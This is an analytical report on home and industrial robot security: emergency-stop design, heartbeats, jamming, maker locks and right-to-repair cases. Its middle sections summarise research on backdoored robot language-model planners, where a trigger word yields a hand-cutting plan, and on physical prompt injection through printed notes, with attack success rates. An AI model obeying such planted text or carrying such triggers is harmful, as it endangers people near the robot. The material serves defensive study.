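In 2017, IOActive examined robot arms from Universal Robots, which work alongside people in factories. It combined six flaws to change the arms' safety limits and disable their emergency buttons and sensors over the network. The buttons sent a signal to the arm's safety system, so their effect depended on settings that an intruder could change. IOActive published a video of an arm swinging wildly, but it did much of the work on the maker's simulator, which runs the arm's real control program, so the result is stronger evidence about the software than about any particular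 factory.

IOActive had reported the flaws that January. Universal Robots' software update in May did not fix them, according to Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot*. Engadget (2017) reported that IOActive also found security flaws in consumer robots from SoftBank and UBTech. These findings are too old to show whether current models are vulnerable, but any button that depends on changeable settings has the same weakness in principle.

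### Intruders and the Vision 60's stop command

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells for military and industrial work rather than to households. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory published on 27 July, describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app. One, a missing login check, let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, drive it and send its Stop and E-Stop commands. Another let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

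An intruder on the remote channel could stop the robot against the operator's wishes, or drive it while the operator's stop command had no effect. A switch wired to the motor power would still work if someone could safely get close enough to press it.

An earlier advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), reported that an intruder could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control. INCIBE listed no fix and no known attacks in either advisory. The evidence concerns one specialised robot, but some home robots, including the HOBOT window cleaner, have also lacked login checks.

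### The standard stop categories

Engineers divide machine stops into three categories, which the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them:

- **Category 0:** the machine loses power immediately.
- **Category 1:** the machine comes to a controlled stop and then loses power.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

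A category 0 stop depends least on software, but it is uncontrolled. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can, so an arm may leave its planned path. A category 1 stop is smoother, but the controller has to work properly until the machine stops moving. A hardware timer can limit that dependence by cutting the power after a fixed time, even if the machine is still moving. After a category 2 stop, the machine depends on its controller for as long as it remains stopped.

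Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has two stop options that resemble categories 0 and 1. According to the company's *E-Stop Service*, one cuts motor power at once, while the other makes the robot try to stop and sit down first. The company's *Robot Services* recommends having Spot sit down first where possible, because it drops if it loses power abruptly.

### Why a humanoid has no simple safe state

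A robot vacuum that loses power on a level floor stays where it is, but a standing humanoid collapses because its motors must make constant small corrections to keep it balanced. It could fall on a child or drop a pan of hot water. Fortune reports that NEO sometimes falls over even in ordinary use.

Ding, Cui and colleagues studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1 in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). For comparison, they used a conventional emergency stop, in which two heavy-duty switches disconnect a machine's power. Those switches have an estimated dangerous failure rate of about 1.45 per billion hours. Nobody has established a similar figure for the software that keeps a humanoid upright.

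Even when that software works, a humanoid cannot always stop at once. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put it down first, and stopping too sharply can tip it over.

The designer therefore has to choose between two risks. Cutting the power works even if an intruder controls the software, but the robot falls. A controlled stop keeps the robot standing only if the balance software still works and nobody has tampered with it. Tampering is a real risk for the G1, since UniBLEed gave attackers root access to the computer that controls its movement.

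A robot can also hit something while it is stopping. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated a G1 picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. At about 28% of the moments they sampled, an emergency stop ended in a collision or a fall. Typically, the feet stayed still while the upper body hit something as it moved to the standard stopping pose. The stopping routine ignored nearby objects, so one that accounted for them would probably fail less often.

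The team then trained a program to predict whether the robot could stop safely. At its most cautious setting, the program recognised more than 99% of the unsafe moments but also rejected about 38% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that this accuracy meets SIL 2, a recognised level of industrial safety. Although the two papers share three authors, Ding and colleagues write that such a program is not enough for certification by itself. The more cautious view is convincing because a safety level depends on how often the whole system fails dangerously, which one program's accuracy does not establish.

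*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes that when a robot cannot stop on its feet, it should fall with its joints resisting the movement instead of going limp. This may soften the fall, but it doesn't help somebody underneath.

Melonee Wise, speaking as Agility Robotics' chief product officer, told an industry conference that humanoids lacked even an "easy big red button", Tech Briefs reports. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third version of the company's humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall if it lost contact with the controller.

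Agility later put a separate safety computer inside Digit and added a category 1 stop, so the robot can now come to a controlled halt without a working link. The company still keeps Digit behind barriers wherever its movement or balance could endanger workers, which suggests that much risk remains. ISO is developing a safety standard for self-balancing robots, but it covers industrial machines and is still a committee draft.

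Another solution is to build a robot that does not have to balance. Sunday, which makes a wheeled home robot called Memo, says owners can cut its power in any state without making it fall. But wheels alone do not guarantee stability. Hello Robot warns that its wheeled robot, Stretch, can topple if it hits a bump or pushes too hard with its arm raised.

### Heartbeats and lost contact

A robot that stops only when it receives a stop command may keep moving after it loses contact. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that went out of range just before its stop command arrived. Its motor controller kept carrying out the last order it had received.

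With a heartbeat, the controller sends the robot regular messages, and the robot halts if none arrives within a set time, called the timeout, so a lost connection also stops the robot. Spot also checks that each message is fresh by sending the controller a new number, from which the controller must calculate the correct answer. This blocks replay attacks, but a correct answer doesn't show who sent it, because the calculation is public.

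Ding and colleagues interrupted a G1 robot's connection in four ways, with three trials of each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell. Twelve trials are too few to show how often it would fall in long use, and the team did not tamper with the balance software.

The timeout determines how far a robot can travel before it reacts to lost contact. Suppose a humanoid walks at 0.5 metres a second with a timeout of 0.3 seconds, the limit *Athena* gives for its rescue robot. In the worst case, contact fails just after a heartbeat arrives, and the robot walks 15 centimetres before the timeout expires.

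Ding and colleagues measured up to 1 second for the G1 to stop once it had received the instruction. If the robot slows evenly over that second, it travels another 25 centimetres:

distance = speed × timeout + ½ × speed × stopping time

= 0.5 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.40 metres

With a timeout of 3 seconds, the same robot would travel 1.75 metres, which could take it across a landing to the top of the stairs. Someone could also be walking towards the robot. At 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed assumed in the standard for positioning safety sensors, they would cover about 2.1 metres in the 1.3 seconds the robot needs to react and stop. For comparison, Rainbow Robotics tells users of its four-legged RBQ to allow up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground.

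A short timeout also makes the robot halt whenever the home Wi-Fi falters, so owners or developers may choose a longer one. Spot's main heartbeat accepts a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours, which would give almost no protection.

### Jamming a heartbeat

If a robot stops whenever it loses a regular "heartbeat" signal, a jammer can stop it without a password. Without a heartbeat, a jammer can block the owner's stop command while the robot keeps moving. Stopping is usually the better way to fail, particularly in teleoperation, where the remote operator may be the only person watching for danger. But a vacuum that detects obstacles itself and has a working power switch can reasonably finish the room without Wi-Fi.

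Losing contact may be more dangerous for a robot with legs. Sabouri (2026) warns in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* that a 50-millisecond delay could make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs. But the same survey lists delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for handheld controllers, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of machine. The danger depends on whether the robot does its own balance calculations, because a robot that does can keep its footing without the operator.

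A backup connection can reduce unnecessary stops. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (2026), a wheeled robot detected jamming and switched to another link, restoring control in 141 milliseconds on average. The tests used a simple jammer that transmitted a continuous signal, not one that could follow the robot from one frequency to another.

### A channel that can only stop the robot

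A designer can limit the damage from a stolen override by building a channel that carries only a stop command. The receiver should be separate from the main computer, like Musk's proposed chip, because a "stop-only" message sent to the main computer might exploit a flaw in its software.

Someone who stole access to this channel could still make the robot useless. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) demonstrated this on the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. The Raven's software halted the whole robot if it received a command to move too fast or outside the permitted area. The researchers triggered the halt by sending such commands over the network. Repeating the commands prevented anyone from resetting the robot, which would have made an operation impossible. The researchers concluded that an emergency stop can reduce safety when an attacker has access to the system.

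The Raven accepted commands from any sender, so authentication would have blocked this attack. When the researchers encrypted the traffic, they found no noticeable extra load on the processor and about 3 megabytes of extra memory use. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) describes a portable factory stop switch with both encryption and authentication. These measures prevent forged commands but cannot prevent jamming.

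A thief could also choose a harmful moment to stop the robot, such as when a humanoid is on the stairs or supporting someone getting out of a chair. A robot that halts in a doorway could block the way out during a fire. The designer has to decide what "stop" means for each task. For the HOBOT window cleaner, it should mean halting movement while keeping the suction on.

If the stop channel uses a heartbeat, a thief who can forge it may be able to keep the robot running. Spot's motors can have power only while every registered controller sends a heartbeat that permits it. The heartbeat does not start the motors, but a forged one might hide that the real controller has lost contact. Requiring heartbeats from two separate controllers makes this harder, because either one can still stop the robot.

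The designer must also decide who can restart the robot. In Ding and colleagues' system, the G1 could not move again until a person had acknowledged the stop. If that person has to press a button on the robot, a remote intruder cannot cancel a genuine emergency stop. But someone then has to walk over to the robot after every false alarm, and a household that does this several times a day may ask to have the remote stop disconnected.

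## What dangers remain when the remote channel is gone?

A stranger in another country cannot reach a home robot that has no radio or internet connection, but someone can still tamper with it by hand or plant harmful behaviour in its software before the owner buys it. If the robot takes spoken or written instructions, people other than its owner can instruct it too. Flaws that the maker discovers later tend to stay in the robot, because the maker cannot fix them without the owner's help.

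A robot taken off the internet can still be reachable by radio. The second robot that Darknavy hijacked at GEEKCon was on no network, but its short-range radio still worked. Even a robot with no working radio is not safe from everyone.

### Someone with the robot in hand

Anyone nearby can walk up to a humanoid, whereas most important computers are kept behind a locked door, as Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 89 studies that they sorted into 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. In a home, the people with this access include guests, cleaners, lodgers and repairers.

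The most serious hands-on attack in the survey is replacing the firmware through a debug port, a connector that engineers use for testing. The new firmware survives a restart, and security software often misses it because the firmware runs at a lower level. In the survey's example, an industrial robot's handheld control unit accepted unsigned software, which let researchers show the operator false information about what the robot was doing. A signature check would have blocked that change, but it would not detect a sabotaged part. In another experiment, researchers altered the design of a 3D-printed drone propeller, and the propeller passed a visual inspection but broke in flight.

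Much of this evidence comes from industrial arms, drones and cars, and Surve and colleagues infer that humanoids have the same weaknesses. The inference is reasonable for firmware, because a debug port works much the same way in any machine.

Leaving out the radio limits what a tamperer gains. The researcher who opened one Shark vacuum could command others, because its credentials worked over the internet. Opening an unconnected vacuum gives control of that vacuum only. It cannot stream video, but it could store recordings for someone to collect, and a person who has the case open could fit a radio. Someone already in the house usually has easier ways to do harm, so tampering makes most sense for a person who wants the harm to happen later, such as an abusive former partner who is about to move out.

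### Behaviour planted before the sale

A previous owner with root access can leave a program on a second-hand robot, and a factory reset may not remove it. Yarbo's support tunnel, for example, survived resets. If the robot has no radio, the program cannot receive commands, but it can wait for a particular date or movement. Surve and colleagues list such "logic bombs", which researchers have hidden in industrial controllers.

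Robots that learn from examples can carry planted behaviour that is harder to find, because there is no separate program to look for. An attacker puts altered examples into the training data, and the robot works normally until it meets a trigger. Researchers call this a backdoor or Trojan, although it doesn't give the attacker a way to log in.

The best-known test comes from Binghamton University in New York. Its robot used a large language model to plan tasks. The planner turns a request for sliced apple into steps such as finding the apple, putting it on the board and picking up the knife. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) altered about a tenth of the examples used to adapt the planner to household work. The planner then behaved normally unless a request contained a secret trigger word, which made it produce a plan that ended with cutting a hand.

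In tests of planning alone on seven language models, each trigger worked at least 97% of the time, and requests without a trigger produced normal plans more than 99% of the time. When the team planted 20 triggers in one planner, other words set off the harmful plan in 1.6% of cases, so an owner would be unlikely to discover the behaviour by accident.

The team also ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand. DeGeurin (2026) reported the work in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* after the team presented it at IROS, a robotics conference. The headline overstates the test, a staged demonstration that did not measure how often the physical attack would succeed.

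Before the robot went into use, the attacker had to supply the training examples or gain access to the process that tuned the planner. Later, someone had to include the trigger word in a request. The attacker did not need access to the robot's hardware or the main language model.

This behaviour would persist without the radio. In the Binghamton design, the main model runs on a central server, so an unconnected robot would need its own copy. But the attack alters a small set of settings that belongs to the robot, which would remain. A signed update offers no protection if the maker unknowingly signs the altered settings. According to DeGeurin, the team has designed a defence, also based on a language model, that might catch a harmful plan before the robot carries it out.

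Some planted behaviour can be triggered without anyone speaking. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), researchers altered five training recordings for a robot arm. The arm still sorted parts correctly in up to ten out of ten runs, but it dropped an item when a particular ordinary workshop object was in view. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger was the arm's starting position, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across five models. Triggers like these could occur in someone's kitchen with no attacker nearby. Both studies were laboratory work by researchers who controlled the training data, so they do not show how easily a criminal could corrupt a commercial robot.

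### Microphones and cameras as control channels

A robot without a radio still has a remote channel if it obeys what it hears through a microphone or reads through a camera. A radio channel can at least require a cryptographic key, but a language model receives both the owner's request and the words on a nearby poster as input, and the words alone do not prove who wrote them. VicOne's flyer exploited this. According to iThome, the robot dog's model reassessed the scene after the camera scanned the flyer's text.

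A vacuum with buttons and bump sensors has no such channel. The danger comes with the features that make a humanoid easy to use.

Surve and colleagues survey several ways to give a voice-controlled machine orders without its owner noticing. Researchers have hidden commands in songs and in ultrasound, which some microphones pick up but people cannot hear. They have also sent commands by laser through glass, so the attacker does not have to be in the room. Much of this work tested voice assistants and speech-recognition software, so it is better evidence that the listening stage is vulnerable than that a complete attack on a humanoid would work. The survey found few practical, tested defences.

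An intruder who can change what a connected robot says, as Azdoufal did with Eiliko, might also use its speaker to give orders to an unconnected robot in the same house. This is an inference, not a tested attack, but it means that a robot's isolation depends partly on what other devices are in the room.

Even without a remote channel, people may be able to make a robot do harm just by talking to it. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports a demonstration at Black Hat USA, a security conference, in which people talked a Unitree Go2 robot dog into attacking a person. The demonstration shows that this can happen, but not how often it would.

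There is better data on written notes. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, to plan a fruit-sorting task from a photograph of a table with a printed note on it. They tested each combination of 20 misleading notes, three table arrangements and three wordings of the owner's request ten times.

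| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed the note after mentioning it | Overall success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The overall success rate is roughly the share of notes a model reads times the share of those it obeys, so a model can resist by overlooking a note or by refusing it. A harmless note ("Have a nice day!") never caused an error, and neither did notes that looked like ordinary labels. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator, a safety rule or a system update worked best, succeeding in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the request. Giving a model the full sorting rule made it easier to mislead, because a note could then replace the rule.

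These results concern only plans, since no robot arm moved, and the usual error was a plan that put fruit in the wrong basket. The models are also older, so the percentages do not predict how a robot with a current model would behave.

Telling the models to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and to almost zero for the other two. Software that covered all text before the model saw the picture stopped every attack. But a robot that cannot read cannot help much with medicine bottles or food packets, as Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge.

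A robot could also miss a real warning. In one test in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a robot arm's planner ignored a handwritten notice that the paint on a toy was still wet, and planned to pick the toy up. In another, stray words on a piece of art made the planner refuse a legitimate request. The paper's own filter handled both cases correctly, although two cases are very little evidence.

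Printed signs can mislead moving machines too. *CHAI* (2025) describes signs that misled systems for drone landing, driving and tracking, with success rates of up to 93%. It also describes a test on a small robotic vehicle. The researchers used software to search for effective wording, so a casual prankster would probably do worse.

### Ordinary requests in a bad order

Someone could also cause a collision by asking a robot to do something reasonable at the wrong moment. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Arizona State and Carnegie Mellon universities, demonstrated this with safety filters.

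A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's movement planner and its motors. It compares each planned movement with the positions of nearby obstacles. If the robot is too close, the filter substitutes the most similar movement that takes it back towards safety. In its simplest form, the filter uses a score:

safety score = minimum allowed distance − actual distance

A score of zero or less is safe. When the score rises above zero, the filter allows only movements that lower it at a set speed, called the "escape rate".

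That rate is difficult to choose. As a simplified example, suppose an arm is moving at 0.5 metres a second when the filter steps in, 5 centimetres from a shelf:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

If the filter's setting produces braking of 2 metres per second squared, the arm needs 6.25 centimetres to stop and hits the shelf. At 4, it needs about 3.1 centimetres and stops in time. If the setting requires 10 but the joints can brake at only 6 in their current position, the filter's calculation has no solution, even though braking at 6 would have been enough. Real filters handle many joints and obstacles at once. The ones in the study also plan only the next step, so a correction that helps now can leave the robot with no safe movement a moment later.

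The order of a robot's tasks can affect safety. A robot may be able to move its arm safely from A to B and from A to C. But if somebody adds C on the way to B, the arm approaches B from a different position and at a different speed, and may hit something. Bao and colleagues imagine a hospital robot that is delivering medicine when a visitor asks it for a glass of water.

They tested seven filters:

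| Filter | How it works |
|---|---|
| Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) | Requires a fixed escape rate once the robot is too close |
| Sublevel Safe Set (SSS) | Requires a faster escape the further the robot is past the limit |
| Control Barrier Function (CBF) | Limits changes in the score at all times, even at a safe distance |
| Relaxed SSA, relaxed SSS and relaxed CBF | Can weaken the requirement if the robot cannot meet it |
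| Projected SSA | Finds the smallest weakening that works, then the movement closest to the plan |

In simulations with one obstacle, the team found a harmful sequence for every filter. They then picked one sequence at random for each filter and repeated it on a real Unitree G1, where the failures happened too. The trial used only the robot's upper body and an obstacle that did not move, partly because a collision could have wrecked the robot. The trial shows that the problem exists outside a simulator, but it is far too small to show how common the problem is.

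The paper gives inconsistent figures for SIREN, the team's program for finding harmful sequences. According to the abstract, SIREN found three times as many attacks as a random search. In the results, SIREN found 3,277 and the random search found 1,760, a ratio of 1.86, which matches the introduction. The smaller ratio is the one to use. The text also gives 35 test scenarios, but the results table has 40. The table's percentages fit 40, since 125 trials in each scenario makes 5,000, and 3,277 is 65.5% of that.

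About 35% of the random search's trials produced a failure, which is the more worrying result for a household because it suggests that an owner could cause one by accident. But Bao and colleagues chose these scenarios because they already knew them to be vulnerable, and they say they cannot estimate how often such scenarios would arise.

A deliberate attack requires a lot of preparation. The study assumes that the attacker knows the filter's settings, the layout of the room and the robot's current task, and can add a task to the robot's schedule. It does not examine how the attacker would add the task. With an unconnected home robot, the attacker would probably have to ask it in person. A maker could have the robot finish its scheduled tasks before accepting new ones, but then the owner could not ask it to collect a cup on its way to the kitchen.

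### Repairs that never arrive

An unconnected robot does not need many of the security repairs that connected robots need. SharkNinja's July fix, for example, corrected permissions on a cloud service that an unconnected vacuum would never have used. But an unconnected robot can also miss repairs for its other faults. A Yarbo mower that missed the update for its forbidden-area fault could keep driving where its owner had barred it. A badly adjusted safety filter could also go uncorrected, as could planted behaviour discovered in a robot's planner after the sale.

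Researchers also keep finding flaws in the general-purpose software that robots depend on. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's AI models found more than a hundred flaws in one component of Linux, an operating system that many humanoids use. An attacker would still need a way to run a program on an unconnected robot, so these flaws mostly help someone who already has physical access to it.

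A maker can offer updates by cable, but the owner has to hear about the problem and find the right version. Even specialists can struggle to identify that version. When The Hacker News covered the two G1 EDU flaws in August 2026, nobody had verified which firmware versions fixed them.

However, a connection helps only if the maker issues a fix. About half of the robot flaws in the December 2026 database had no confirmed fix, so owners of connected robots may also have to wait, and the flaw is exposed to the internet while they do.

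### The effect on each threat

| Threat | Effect of leaving out every radio and internet connection |
|---|---|
| A cloud flaw that exposes a whole fleet | Removed |
| A stolen support login | Removed as a way in from outside |
| Takeover by Bluetooth, including spread between robots | Removed |
| Misleading speech or signs | Narrowed to people or devices that the robot can hear, and text that it can see |
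| A harmful sequence of tasks | Narrowed mainly to people who can speak to the robot or use its controls |
| Tampering by hand | Still possible, but confined to one robot at a time |
| Behaviour planted before sale | Largely unchanged if the trigger is an object or a position |
| Faults discovered after sale | Worse, because each repair depends on the owner |

Leaving out the connection protects a simple robot much better than a complex one. Without it, a vacuum with buttons and bump sensors has almost no exposure to attack, and little of its software needs repair. People nearby still have several ways to misdirect a humanoid that listens, reads and plans its own movements, and such a robot is also the most likely to need its mistakes corrected after the sale.

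## Who controls a robot that is locked against tampering?

The maker usually controls a locked robot, because only the maker holds the keys that the robot accepts. Leaving out the radio doesn't stop someone who can open the case, so many makers also lock the software. These locks check for a key rather than ownership, so they block an owner without a key just as they block an intruder. That owner needs the maker's help to change anything that the app doesn't offer.

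### How the locks work

Secure start-up relies on a pair of matching keys. The maker keeps the private key and signs software with it. The public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one, goes permanently into the robot's main chip. Valetudo's *Dreame rooting and installation*, a guide to putting replacement software on Dreame vacuum cleaners, describes the sequence on some models:

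1. The chip checks the signature on the bootloader, the small program that runs first.
2. The bootloader checks the signature on the main system.
3. The system starts only if both signatures are valid.

Anyone who edits the system's files without first defeating this scheme ends up with a robot that will not start.

With signed updates, the robot applies the same test to new firmware when it arrives. Secure start-up is still necessary because someone with a cable might bypass the update program and write directly to the robot's memory. Makers can also give each robot its own root password and close the service ports that engineers used in the factory.

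| Lock | What gets past it | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure start-up | Software signed with the private key | The maker |
| Signed update | Firmware signed with the private key | The maker |
| Unique root password | The password for that robot | The maker, and the owner if the maker shares it |
| Closed service port | Service equipment or a service code | The maker and its repairers |

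Suppose an owner wants to stop a vacuum from sending maps of the house to its maker, and a burglar wants the same vacuum to send the maps to him. Each of them edits one file. Either edit changes the firmware's digest, a short number calculated from its contents, so the maker's old signature no longer matches. Neither person has the private key, so neither can make a new signature. The robot's test is:

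accept the firmware only if Verify(public key, firmware, signature) = true

That test does not depend on who bought the robot or why they edited the file, so the robot rejects both versions. The maker could sign either version, and the robot would then accept it.

Yarbo created a similar lock by giving each robot its own root password and withholding the passwords from owners. Hollister thought Yarbo was right to lock down its robots, and reported that the first 1,000 had already received the change.

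Unique passwords limit a thief to one mower, and withholding those passwords from owners adds much less protection. If Yarbo printed each password on a card in the box, an owner might lose the card or read it out to a fraudster, but only that owner's robot would be at risk. Physical safety is a better argument for withholding the passwords. An owner with root access could switch off obstacle detection on a 90 kg machine with blades, which might then run into someone else.

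### Valetudo and the maker's lock

Valetudo is free software that replaces a robot vacuum's cloud service with a program on the robot, so the owner can control it over the home network. Installing it has become harder as makers have improved their locks. Some early Xiaomi vacuums accepted unsigned firmware over Wi-Fi, so owners did not have to open the case. Xiaomi later disabled local updates, and according to Valetudo, robots made after March 2020 do not accept them even after a factory reset. One method for later Roborock models takes one to two hours and requires dismantling the robot and destroying its warranty seals. On some Dreame models, the installer has to bypass secure boot.

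Each of these routes is also a security flaw. A vacuum that accepts unsigned firmware from its owner will also accept it from an intruder. Owners of these models have control only because the maker's security is imperfect, and they lose it when the maker fixes the flaws.

Owners who replace the firmware also have to trust someone new. For many models, the replacement comes from an online service run by Dennis Giese, one of the researchers who warned Ecovacs about its PIN check. Valetudo's developer acknowledges the irony of using a cloud service to free a robot from the cloud. On some Dreame vacuums, the developer may need to check data from the owner's robot by hand before the firmware can be built, and he warns of delays because he has a life outside this work. Volunteers may well deserve more trust than a company with an interest in the data, but there are few of them and they have no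 obligation to the owner. A failed installation can also ruin the robot, so the guides tell owners to back up its calibration data first.

A maker can offer local control without giving up its lock. In October 2026, DJI introduced a Local Data Mode for the Romo 2 that stores and processes data on the robot instead of in the cloud. The vacuum can still navigate, avoid obstacles and clean in this mode (Wilmot, 2026, *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*). This gives owners most of what Valetudo provides with much less effort. But the setting is part of DJI's firmware, so DJI could change it in an update. At launch, the mode was also available only on the Romo 2, which left out the owners whose vacuums Azdoufal had reached in February.

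### The disabled iLife vacuum

Harishankar Narayanan, a software engineer, noticed that his $300 iLife A11 vacuum was constantly sending logs and other data to its maker. He blocked the addresses that received the data, but not the update servers. A few days later the vacuum would not turn on. The service centre found nothing wrong and sent it back, and it worked for a few days before failing again. This happened several times, until the centre refused to take it because the warranty had run out.

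Narayanan then took the vacuum apart. Its debugging connection gave him root access without a password. He found in the logs a "kill" command whose timestamp matched the moment the vacuum stopped working. When he reversed the command, the vacuum started again, and he now runs it without the maker's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* explains the repeated failures by suggesting that technicians reset the firmware, which removed the command, and then tested the vacuum on a network that blocked nothing.

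Almost everything known about the case comes from Narayanan's blog. Polskie Radio's *Chinese robot vacuum bricked after blocking data, engineer says in privacy row* (2025) attributes the claims to him, while Hackaday's *Robot Phone Home or Else* (2025) treats the deliberate command as fact. None of this coverage gives iLife's side, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a second A11. A reply to a post by corbet on a Linux developers' social network objected that the accusation of retaliation depends on interpreting a single log line.

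The motive is uncertain, but the evidence suggests that software disabled the vacuum. Narayanan's iLife vacuum worked at the service centre, failed at home and worked again when he reversed a command. That command could have come from a person, an automatic rule on the server, or a program in the vacuum that shut it down when it could not reach the maker's servers. Narayanan left open whether the shutdown was a punishment or automated enforcement. A Tom's Hardware reader suggested a more innocent reason, that a maker might not want its robots running unmonitored in case one became dangerous. If so, iLife should have told the owner, and its service centre should have known.

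Narayanan also found a program that allowed full remote control. The maker could therefore have accessed the vacuum remotely, but the program doesn't show that it did. A commenter on Hackaday's article had little doubt that two other iLife models, the A12 and the A30, behave the same way, but this is a guess.

Narayanan could repair the vacuum only because iLife had left its service port unprotected. A properly secured port would have kept out intruders who connected by cable, but it would also have prevented him from reading the log and repairing the vacuum.

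### The end of Moxie's service

Moxie was a talking robot for children, and some families used it to help autistic children practise social skills. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing and expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days (Axios, *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters*, 2024). The robots depended on servers that the company could no longer afford. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026), which summarises a report by the journalist Sara Harrison, describes videos of distraught children and parents searching online for a way to keep the robot going.

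Both sides agree on the main facts of this case. Embodied explained in its *Closing FAQs* that its lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute and that it couldn't find another in time. It said it could not offer refunds, but would try to prioritize purchases from the previous 30 days if anyone bought its assets. It noted that its terms of service allowed it to end the service without notice. It also promised to delete the personal data it held unless a buyer took over the company, in which case the buyer would receive the data.

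Embodied also told parents in the FAQ that nobody could reproduce Moxie's cloud functions locally. Within weeks, the company released OpenMoxie, which lets owners run a server for the robot at home. The FAQ answer was therefore wrong, although Embodied may have believed it at the time.

A robot could use OpenMoxie only after installing one last update from Embodied's servers, and Embodied warned in *OpenMoxie Release* that those servers would close by 30 January 2025. *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, a discussion on a hobby forum, gives 17 January as the planned release date, so families had about two weeks between the program's release and the servers' closure. Embodied offered no technical support and directed owners to Reddit.

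Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* suggests that many owners may have missed the update or been unable to complete the setup, but nobody has published a count. One forum user could not get a Moxie onto Wi-Fi to install the update. In *Moxie Software Updates Thread*, another owner, who had bought a Moxie second-hand, could not pair it with the app and so had the robot but could not update it.

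Six Degrees of Robotics argues for end-of-life standards, including software escrow, in which a maker deposits its software with a third party that releases it if the company fails. Escrow would work well for a local server program but would be dangerous for the private signing key, because anyone who downloaded the key could sign firmware for every robot of that model still in use. A final update that let each owner add their own key would be safer.

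### When an owner may break the lock

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing a lock that protects copyrighted software, which includes most firmware. The Librarian of Congress grants exceptions every three years. The current set, from October 2024, lets people bypass the lock on a lawfully acquired consumer device when necessary to diagnose, maintain or repair it. Repair means restoring the device to its original specifications.

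An American whose vacuum was disabled by its maker would seem to qualify for the repair exception, and the owner of a Moxie with no server probably would too. Installing Valetudo on a working vacuum is harder to describe as repair. Campaigners asked for an exception that also covered modifying devices, but in 2021 the Copyright Office recommended only the narrower one for repair. The exceptions also cover bypassing a lock but not supplying the tools to do it. Most owners could not make such a tool themselves, so they may rarely be able to use their right to repair.

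The European Union's 2024 repair directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, prohibits makers from using software to obstruct the repair of listed products unless they have a legitimate reason. The list includes vacuum cleaners, but when the directive was adopted, the list relied on an older regulation that excludes robot vacuums.

### Schoen's owner override

A lock could distinguish owners from intruders by testing for something that only an owner is likely to have. In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed testing for physical presence in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk*, an idea he called "owner override". It gives the owner power over a computer's security system, whereas the other overrides described here are commands to stop or steer.

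Schoen wrote about a plan to put a security chip in personal computers. The chip would record which software had started and could send another computer a signed report of it, a process called remote attestation. The owner could still run any program, but a website or media company could require the report and refuse to deal with anyone whose software it had not approved. Schoen objected that a machine the owner had paid for would be used to protect other people's interests against the owner.

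Under his proposal, an owner sitting at the computer could make the chip send any report the owner chose, even a false one, but a program or a remote intruder could not. If an intruder secretly altered the software, the chip would still report the change, so the owner would keep the security benefit.

The equivalent for a robot could include a button inside the case that lets the owner add a second signing key, so that the robot accepts the owner's firmware as well as the maker's. Google's Chromebooks have a similar developer mode, which erases the user's local data when switched on and displays a warning at each start. Schoen's proposal would go further and let the modified robot report to the maker's server that it was running standard firmware.

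One objection is that owners can be tricked. A caller who claims to be from the maker might talk someone through pressing the button and installing "urgent" software. Requiring physical presence prevents a silent takeover of a whole fleet, because the fraudster has to persuade each owner separately. A warning and a day's delay would defeat many hurried scams, but some would still succeed, and the people most likely to be fooled may be the ones who rely most on a robot's help. Someone other than the owner, such as a cleaner or a lodger, could also press the button.

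Supporters of trusted computing complained that attestation is worthless to other people if an owner can forge it. A company could not rely on a report from a customer's computer, and online game players could not be sure their opponents weren't cheating. Schoen accepted this drawback because he thought the owner should decide what the computer reveals.

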